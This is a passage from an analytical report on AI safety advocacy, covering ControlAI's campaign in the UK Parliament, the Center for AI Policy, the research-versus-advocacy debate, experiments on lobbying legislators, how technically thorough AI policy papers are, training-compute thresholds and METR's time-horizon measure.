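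Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, reported a success rate of about one in two among the UK lawmakers briefed, up from one in three the year before. Better briefings could explain the rise, but so could a change in who attends, since a parliamentarian who comes on a friend's recommendation is easier to convince.

The closest thing to an outside assessment appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose these ties and that ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft.

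They count 125 supporters as of May 5, 2026, with 32 in devolved legislatures and the other 93 split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The ranking changes if it includes only MPs, who can pass a bill over the Lords' objections. The table shows a yearly rate for MPs, calculated from lgonza's totals.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
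| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | about 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited at the same pace as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two. It had a harder start because few parliamentarians had heard of superintelligence, while voters and newspapers already cared about climate change and the European Union. The Big Ask also required less of MPs, who only had to add their names to an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that rarely leads to a debate. But the Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act 2008, and ControlAI has not yet changed a law.

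ControlAI's supporters are also mostly backbenchers, and the group has little access to ministers. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. A hundred sympathetic parliamentarians can embarrass a minister in a debate, but they don't take part when officials choose the definitions.

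### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington wanted Congress to create a regulator for the most powerful AI models, and it wrote a bill to do so. By its own count, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in about two years, along with eight larger briefings on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI agents. CAIP mostly met aides, whereas ControlAI usually meets the parliamentarian. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, estimated that a typical aide with several subjects to cover has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one meeting could take up all of that time.

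The meetings often covered basic facts. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe's recollections from early 2025, which describe a Representative who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model to see how it works, and a district office director who asked for material explaining what a data centre is. At least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. That is a legal point rather than a technical one, and a staffer could learn it in a minute and act on it the same week.

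CAIP's model bill would have required a licence for the most powerful models, with independent auditors to evaluate them. It also covered hardware security, legal liability and emergency powers. A bill has to be more specific than a campaign statement. CAIP had to define which models its bill applied to, for example, and did so partly by training compute, with a standards office to revise the threshold as the technology changed. It estimated that the bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. CAIP also drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and developers' emergency planning, which had a better chance of passing.

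Congress has passed nothing like the main bill. CAIP's clearest results were smaller. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their own drafts, including one that gave safety officials financial independence. Former staff admit they don't know how much difference the organisation made.

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its former staff blame funders for preferring research, but they also say CAIP hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about strategy. Other advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, found funders during the same period, so a general dislike of advocacy cannot be the whole explanation.

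### The case for moving people from research to advocacy

As the money ran out, Green-Lowe drew on CAIP's troubles to make a general argument in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He argues that an AI company that releases a model early keeps most of the profit, while the public suffers much of the harm if something goes wrong. Better knowledge alone won't change this, in his view, because companies that read the research would still face the same incentives. Legislators could change those incentives, but he thinks good policy ideas won't reach them unless someone presents the ideas and keeps arguing for them.

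From job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he then estimates that the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates work on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count leaves out technical safety researchers, government employees and anyone who wants to leave AI to the companies. He has not published the underlying list, though he offered to show it to people with specific doubts.

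Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is backwards. He compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but five surveyors do little for a single carpenter. The value of research, he says, therefore depends on how many advocates there are to use it. Much of it is also several steps removed from any law. A paper that weighs broad types of regulation may help someone write a paper on a particular policy, which may help someone else draft a bill, which an advocate still has to bring to a congressional office.

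He says this has left "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has drafted as law or promoted to legislators, and he lists eleven of them. He concludes that funders should move money to advocacy immediately, because a law can take years to pass and put into effect, and powerful AI may arrive sooner.

Green-Lowe also expresses the argument as a formula, in which the value of the whole effort is the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the best split of his 258 people is half and half, which would produce about 48% more value than the present split. This supports moving many researchers into advocacy, but not his stronger claim that advocates should outnumber researchers, which requires the returns to research to diminish faster than the returns to advocacy.

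Others who do this work have supported the case. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argues that basic safety measures already exist and that companies don't apply them because too few policymakers are worried. The essay reports a word search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, in which 518 mentioned "cyber" and only 15 mentioned "superintelligence". Its author acknowledges running an organisation that would benefit from a shift to advocacy. Another explanation for the word counts is that many of these organisations know the argument about superintelligence and consider other harms more pressing.

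### Objections to more advocacy

The disagreement is partly about the count, because RAND and CSET researchers brief officials as well as write papers, and their job titles only roughly show how they spend their time. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a specialist. That only reduces the ratio to a little under three to one.

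Another objection is that unused ideas may be a sign of a healthy system. Many policies look good in outline but prove impractical or harmful when studied, so researchers ought to produce more proposals than anyone drafts. To answer this objection, Green-Lowe would need to show that experts who looked closely at each of the eleven orphaned policies still wanted it.

Critics worry more that advocacy can do lasting damage by turning a nonpartisan question into a partisan one. Some readers of Green-Lowe's posts thought this had already happened when advocates worked with the Biden administration on its executive order on AI, which President Trump later repealed. Green-Lowe replied that Republicans mainly objected to Biden, and that the mistake was to support a measure with no Republican backing. His remedy is to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. ControlAI's experience in Britain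 is mildly encouraging, because García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's party made less difference to a meeting than personal background, such as training in computer science.

Advocacy can also lock in a flawed rule. Congress rarely repeals a law outright, so a badly chosen threshold could outlast the technology it was written for. Defenders of advocacy answer that drafters can include an expiry date or let an agency update the details, as CAIP's model bill did. The CeSIA essay adds that the present lack of rules is also a flawed regime. These answers are reasonable if drafters are careful, but they depend on technical skill, which CAIP's own staff said the organization was short of.

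Green-Lowe's argument is strongest for policies that are ready to use. Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies needs no new science, and a few persistent advocates could plausibly determine whether it passes. The argument is much weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because ten more advocates could help the bill pass but could not tell its independent verifiers what to measure.

### Experiments on outreach to legislators

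Both sides of the dispute assume that contact with legislators changes how legislators act. Political scientists have tested this by randomly choosing which legislators hear from whom, so that the results aren't skewed by receptive legislators being the ones who agree to meet.

One of these experiments, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), was about AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

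Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show which worked better. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories. Offices in more professional legislatures responded more strongly to both, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones.

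An organisation that wants a legislator's attention therefore gains little by leading with technical material, even on a technical subject like AI. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment could not show which kind of email left an office better informed.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) measured an outcome closer to a vote, whether members of a southern state legislature publicly co-sponsored bills on military veterans. Zelizer was then an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus and briefed 76 legislators himself, one at a time, over a month, according to his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*. He prepared material on 16 bills and drew four at random for each legislator, he told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He could then compare support for the bills a legislator had heard about with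 support for the others.

Briefings raised co-sponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points, from roughly eight co-sponsorships per hundred opportunities to thirteen. Zelizer criticized one bill because of a drafting error, and legislators who heard about the error were less likely to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it. They were evidently responding to what he told them, and not just to the attention. The effect was largest among legislators already inclined to support a bill, while those inclined against it stayed unconvinced, so the briefings widened the gap between the two groups.

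Zelizer also found that the effects of briefings spread between legislators. In data from this experiment and a repeat the following year, legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed moved nearly 80% as much as those who had the briefing themselves. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, when legislators had to decide how to vote. The finding makes García Martínez's description of supporters recruiting their colleagues more believable.

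However, the message may matter less than who delivers it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the 2016 repeat, in which the caucus staffer and an outside advocate used the same information to brief separate, randomly chosen groups of legislators in person. The advocate was a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature. In three further experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent written material to about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet their support for student aid or building grants.

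| Messenger | Contact | Support in control group | Support after contact | Adjusted difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | Meeting | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Meeting | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
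| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the outside messengers had a detectable effect. The tweet experiments are weak evidence because so few legislators tweeted at all. In the first of these experiments, 2.9% and 1.4% correspond to six tweets and three. The CeSIA essay argues that policymakers need to hear a message repeatedly. Legislators who heard from the college lobbyist in both years were no more supportive than the rest, but with such small numbers this is little evidence against the essay's claim.

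The citizen advocate's result is more informative. He met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in their offices to discuss a subject he knew from experience. The margin of error on his result is narrow enough that a five-point gain, which Zelizer's briefings had achieved the year before, is unlikely.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The study compared only one staffer with one advocate, so their personalities may explain some of the difference. Much of the staffer's ten-point gain also arose because two popular bills happened to go mostly to him. After adjustment, his gain is four points. Both that gain and the difference between him and the advocate could be due to chance.

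These results may not carry over to AI. Zelizer's briefings had little competition because no registered lobbyist in the southern state represented veterans, whereas thousands of lobbyists now work on AI in Washington. Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on bills that were already written, and advocates may have more influence earlier, before legislators have formed a view. ControlAI works at that earlier stage, asking legislators for a signature on a subject on which most of them have no settled position.

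ControlAI could test its own briefings in much the same way. It intends to approach every parliamentarian eventually, so it could contact them in random order. After six months, it could compare the speeches, written questions and signatures of everyone it had contacted, including those who refused a meeting, with those of parliamentarians it had not yet contacted. If the effects of briefings spread between colleagues, as Zelizer found, the comparison would understate them, but it would still be better evidence than a count of supporters.

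## What technical coverage is, and why policy papers favour options

ControlAI deliberately leaves dense technical detail out of its briefings. A broader complaint is that the written work of organisations advising legislators offers plenty of policy options but little explanation of the technology. Testing that complaint requires a definition of technical coverage that doesn't simply reward long papers.

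### Four questions to ask of a policy paper

Technical coverage means how fully a document explains how an AI system or proposed safeguard works, what was measured and how, and how uncertain the results are. It also depends on whether the document specifies its proposal closely enough for someone to carry it out, because a vague recommendation often leaves an unsolved technical problem for somebody else.

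Suppose a paper recommends that chatbot companies estimate users' ages from their faces. It could explain the mechanism in two sentences. The software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known. It then looks for similar patterns in a new face. For evidence, the paper would report who tested the software, on whose faces, how often it takes a 15-year-old for an adult, and how much that rate varies between groups of people. A usable specification would set the highest acceptable error rate and name the body that checks it. All of this fits on one page, so a paper's length is a poor guide to its technical coverage.

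Technical vocabulary is not a reliable sign of technical coverage either. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy think tank in Washington, recommends "an ongoing agile AIxBio evaluation and stress-testing program". A legislator reading that phrase would still have to ask which models the government should test, who would test them and what result should cause alarm.

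Counting citations has a similar weakness. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, call a policy document "science-based" if it cites at least one scientific publication. This test is practical for sorting two million documents, but a paper on AI could pass it by citing one study of the labour market, without discussing how a model works.

### The test applied to five documents

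In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios", and participants submitted written statements. Bourgon (2023) wrote as chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Omaar (2023) wrote as a senior policy analyst at ITIF, the think tank that generally favours light regulation. The two statements are about the same length, but only Bourgon explains how current AI works. Like ControlAI's staff in their briefings, he points out that developers train models rather than program them, and that nobody understands the result well. He concludes that people would lose control of a system smarter than they are.

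Omaar argues mainly by analogy. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and Omaar thinks talk of "God-like AI" deserves similar caution. The analogy is a fair reminder that frightening predictions can be wrong. But whether AI resembles a particle accelerator in the relevant ways is a technical question, and her statement gives senators no way to answer it.

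Neither describes a test of an AI model, but the Federation of American Scientists does in background papers for a roundtable it held in June 2025 with more than 50 experts. These summarise early experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, a question on which the evidence is disputed. The papers report that researchers compared attack plans made with and without a chatbot and found no statistically significant difference. They omit the number of participants, which readers need because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

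In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, who works at the AI governance research non-profit GovAI, examines what a worrying test result would mean for the public. His model covers attacks by one person or a very small group. He starts with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates how many of them could make a dangerous virus, how many the authorities would stop and how many would try in a given year. Finally, he estimates the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of people it would kill. He draws on past cases, interviews and a forecasting survey, and explains how he chose the numbers in nearly 50 pages of appendix.

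Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems became good enough at teaching laboratory skills and planning attacks. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate for the present. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records made their own estimates, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Readers who disagree can change the assumptions in an online calculator. A legislator may find the range too wide to act on, but can see which assumptions make it so wide.

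Bourgon is less careful with uncertainty. He concedes that nobody can easily predict when AI will match human abilities, but calls extinction the "most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to control it. He gives no probability and doesn't explain how MIRI reached that judgement. Omaar admits that policymakers cannot know which experts are right about the future. The federation goes further and explains why estimates of biological risk are shaky. For example, much laboratory skill comes from practice, so a correct answer from a chatbot doesn't always lead to a working experiment.

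The proposals differ even more in how exact they are. The federation offers five options, with no budgets, thresholds or legal text. Bourgon lists about ten, including licences for frontier models and a registry of each advanced chip's location, owner and use, but he doesn't define "advanced". Omaar proposes one new institute to watch for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The institute would have to develop the tests for recognising such a system, which is the hardest part of the job.

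A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far more exact. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2026. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could find and check the chips, and they admit that secret state projects or new training methods could defeat the agreement. But the whole plan depends on the claim that developers are not on course to make superintelligent AI safe. They write that they "will not fully defend this claim", and offer general reasons and citations instead.

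| Document | Mechanism | Evidence | Uncertainty | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaar, ITIF, 2023 | No | No | Partly | In outline |
| Bourgon, MIRI, 2023 | Briefly | No | Partly | In outline |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in words | No |
| Righetti, GovAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ranges | Thresholds for concern only |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

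These five documents illustrate the test but are not a sample. All of them concern catastrophic risks, two come from the same organisation, and another reader might grade some of the cells differently. It would be unfair to rank the organisations by this table, because a five-page statement to senators and a report of more than 120 pages serve different purposes. Still, different documents are strongest on evidence and on specification. Righetti meant his estimates to inform decisions about AI, which he left to others. Scher and colleagues wrote rules that an inspector could apply, but a legislator would need to look elsewhere for the full case that the rules are necessary.

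### What other studies have measured

No published study appears to have scored think-tank papers on AI for technical coverage. The claim that their coverage is generally thin therefore rests on observation and individual cases. Several studies that analysed AI policy documents for other purposes give some idea of what a proper test would involve.

The closest model is *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of rules on labelling AI-generated content. It covers 43 bills and laws and six other official documents, mostly from the United States. In the study, a watermark is a detectable pattern that a developer embeds in the text, images or sound that a model produces. Two researchers recorded, for example, whether each document mentioned how to detect the label and whether it mentioned that people might try to remove it. Their answers agreed closely on a shared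 set of documents before they divided up the rest. The study identifies several mismatches between the official documents and what the technology can do. It also found that six bills did not define AI.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study with a simpler measure. It used an AI model's ratings of 684 federal documents, from enacted laws to bills that never passed, on 24 types of risk. A document received the top rating for a risk if it described clear measures against that risk, usually in a paragraph or more. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it received that rating. The rating comes close to answering the question about specification, but it doesn't measure whether the measures would work. The results also suggest that think tanks are not alone in being vague,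 since these documents came from government.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found an imbalance between how 18 state committees' reports treated the benefits and the risks of AI. The researchers scored benefits and risks separately on each subject, giving a report zero for no mention, one for a passing mention and two for a real discussion. The reports ran from five to 100 pages, and the researchers took care not to penalise short ones. On government services, the committees earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. They also tended to discuss risks briefly and in little detail.

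Two studies did include outside organisations. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) covered 40 documents from bodies such as AI Now, Microsoft and the European Commission, and found that 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. The share may well be lower now that chatbots have made AI a familiar subject. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked policy papers from 36 organisations, including RAND, CSET and the Heritage Foundation. A researcher could take a year's AI papers from a similar list, remove the organisations' names and have two people answer the four questions for each paper.

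The best evidence against the claim that think tanks' technical coverage is thin comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied documents from 1998 to 2021 across every area of policy. When American government bodies cited outside documents that drew on science, they cited think tanks more than any other source, whereas for documents without scientific citations they relied mostly on other parts of government. This pattern was especially strong in Congress. A document needed only one scientific citation to count as drawing on science, so the finding cannot show that think tanks explained the science well. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mostly offer opinion.

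### Possible causes of the tilt towards options

If AI policy papers do favour options over explanation, the most obvious reason is that a staffer whose boss wants to act on AI asks for a list of things to do. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable included staff from the offices of Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. The experts there concluded that the main obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of good evidence, but the report still offered policymakers five options, two of which would fund better evidence.

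Yet legislators don't seem to avoid technical material. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, state legislative offices responded about as well to expert information as to stories, and Congress often cites think-tank papers that draw on science. Nobody seems to have tested whether a legislative office would choose a list of options over an explanation of the technology.

Short meetings are probably another reason technical coverage is thin. An aide with half an hour a year for AI cannot spend it on sampling error, and Bourgon had only five pages. But these limits explain the lack of technical detail in briefings better than in papers. The federation's report has more than 20 pages but gives each option only one to three sentences. Righetti put his main results in a three-page summary and the details after it, so busy readers can stop early and their technical advisers can read on.

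The explanation that expertise is hard to obtain has stronger support. In one of the federation's background papers, Oliver Stephenson writes that few people can keep up with both AI and biology, which limits who can assess the risks or design safeguards. Righetti thanks more than 30 people, not counting reviewers, for discussions and interviews over about a year. By contrast, a small think tank could write a list of options in a few days by adapting earlier lists.

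Having experts on staff does not guarantee technical coverage. MIRI spent its early years on technical research and turned towards policy and communications only from mid-2023, according to its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Yet Bourgon's statement in November 2023 described no experiments. Two years later, a MIRI research paper by Scher and colleagues gave exact limits and discussed objections. The difference probably has more to do with the format and the readers than with what MIRI's staff knew.

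Authors may also leave out technical facts because such facts date quickly. One participant in the federation's roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, add that AI researchers publish quickly and that others often cannot reproduce their work, which makes it harder for policymakers to act on the findings. The paper recommends that researchers register their plans in advance, run larger studies and publish negative results. Until researchers do so, think tanks have some reason to be wary of basing a recommendation on a single new result.

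Some technical facts go out of date faster than others. Bourgon's account of how developers train models reappears almost unchanged in Scher and colleagues' paper, but his policy advice dated faster. In a footnote, he warned that President Biden's executive order required companies to report safety test results but didn't clearly require them to run any tests, which could discourage testing. It was a good point, but it lost its immediate use when President Trump repealed the order. Limits on computing also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in two years. Fast change is a weak reason to leave out explanations of how the technology works, though it is a good reason to put a date on test results.

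The evidence is weakest for the idea that funders cause the tilt by rewarding visible policy wins. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy complained of the opposite, that funders preferred research, and Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates fits their account better. Funders could still favour research that ends in a recommendation they can point to. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the federation's report, and one of the institute's staff wrote a background paper for it. But the grant paid for the detailed background papers as well as the vague menu, so this case is weak evidence either way.

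### When less detail may be enough

Thin technical coverage may sometimes be appropriate. Legislators can vote on aircraft safety without calculating the strength of a wing, because they can create an agency and let it hire engineers. On many AI bills, they have to decide which goals matter most, how much power to give the government and whom to trust with it. Experts have no special authority on those questions, and an adviser with good judgement may be more useful than one with more data.

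In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) similarly write that lawmakers face a flood of bills and conflicting testimony with no standard way to compare policies. Their tool scores each proposal on how strongly it emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. A member who cares most about civil rights could use it to quickly see that a bill is mainly about export controls. The tool deliberately doesn't assess whether a policy would work, so a bill could score highly on safety even if it relies on a test that doesn't exist.

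Some think tanks also do enough technical work that calling the whole sector's coverage thin would be unfair. RAND ran one of the experiments on chatbots and biological attacks, and GovAI's reports go through double-blind peer review. RAND, GovAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and about 25 other civil society bodies reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science on general-purpose AI. This is modest evidence, because it shows that these organisations have people who can assess technical work, but not that they pass it on to legislators.

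The argument from judgement is weakest when advisers disagree. At the December 2023 forum, senators had one statement that predicted human extinction and another that compared such fears to a panic over black holes. Both came from people who followed the subject closely. Without test results or a way to compare the two arguments, a senator could only go by reputation or political sympathy. A few paragraphs on what each side would expect to observe if it were right would have given senators something to ask about, though more detail would not have settled the dispute.

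Legislators also need more detail when a bill depends on a particular technology, because they need to know before voting whether the technology can do what the bill requires. They can leave the choice of a safety test to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act largely does. But if a bill requires watermarks, an invisible mark is useless without a tool to detect it, and the rule may achieve little if people can easily remove the mark.

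## Three technical subjects put to the test: computing thresholds, capability tests and open weights

Like rules on watermarks, laws on frontier models depend on technical facts, chiefly how much computing went into a model, what it could do in tests, and whether anyone can download it. One missing detail about any of these can change what a sensible bill would require.

### Estimating training compute

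A law on frontier models has to say which models it covers, and most do so partly by training compute. Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

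6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so this run would take about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $170 million. The cost is part of a threshold's appeal, because nobody crosses it by accident. A developer can also work out before training whether the law will apply, but can run a capability test only once the model exists.

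| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The EU presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish information about the model and report incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Large developers must have a safety plan and report incidents |
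| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | 10²⁶ | Developers must put the model through a federal testing programme before release |
| MIRI's proposed international agreement, 2026 | 10²⁴ | Governments ban the training run |

The model in the example exceeds every threshold in the table. But the formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, and in many recent models that is a small share of the total. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had one trillion parameters, used 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of California's. Two models with a trillion parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold, and a staffer who knows only their advertised size cannot tell which one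 exceeds it.

### What a computing threshold misses

The thresholds in the table don't count the computing that a model uses when it answers, because the developer isn't training anything new. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the trillion-parameter model in the example takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the model first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains from this technique on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

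A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates one trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10²³. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts computing used to generate artificial training data, but even the total of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ is far below the EU's line. The small model won't match the larger one at everything, but it may learn much of a particular skill.

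New York's legislators saw this problem, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. At the prices used above, the distilled model in the example would cost about $3 million. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real cost could be above or below the $5 million limit.

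Fixed thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, in just over two years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today while staying under the EU's threshold.

In one of the best papers on this subject, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models the thresholds will cover. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence. They also tested a moving threshold, which would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would apply to a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. A legislator who has been told that a bill affects "a handful of companies" can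 use these forecasts to judge how long that is likely to stay true.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue instead that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to risk as models gain more from reasoning, and that laws should cover the largest developers as whole companies. A law could identify them by their spending on AI research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly defines large developers by revenue and spending, although there is no public evidence that the paper influenced it. This approach handles reasoning models well but would miss a small company that distils a powerful model cheaply.

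MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much stricter than it may look to someone used to the EU's threshold. It would have banned the training of Kimi K2, a model that anyone could download in 2025.

A legislator who knew all this would probably still want a computing threshold, since little else is as easy to check in advance, but would have reasons not to rely on a single fixed number in the statute. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and cover individual models that fall below it. A bill could also state which computing counts toward the threshold and require tests for smaller models distilled from a frontier model.

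### What a time horizon of 27 hours means

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes what may be the most widely shared measure of their abilities, the "time horizon", introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

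It would be easy to tell a legislator that AI can now work alone for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rules out that reading, because the hours measure how hard a task is for people, and a model usually finishes much faster. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

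chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the same ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about two and a half hours at 80%. This is only an illustration, because the ratio may be different for newer models. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to METR (2026), a list of common misreadings of the measure by one of its creators. Measuring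 a 99% time horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR had in its whole collection at the time.

A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agency that wanted to use such a model would need to know which of these groups its own work resembled.

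The figures are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described a later estimate of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) checked its own assumptions and found that other reasonable choices of curve would have cut the 50% figures for recent models by up to 35%. These ranges come from METR's older collections of tasks, and even the larger one had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The November tasks were meant to help with this.

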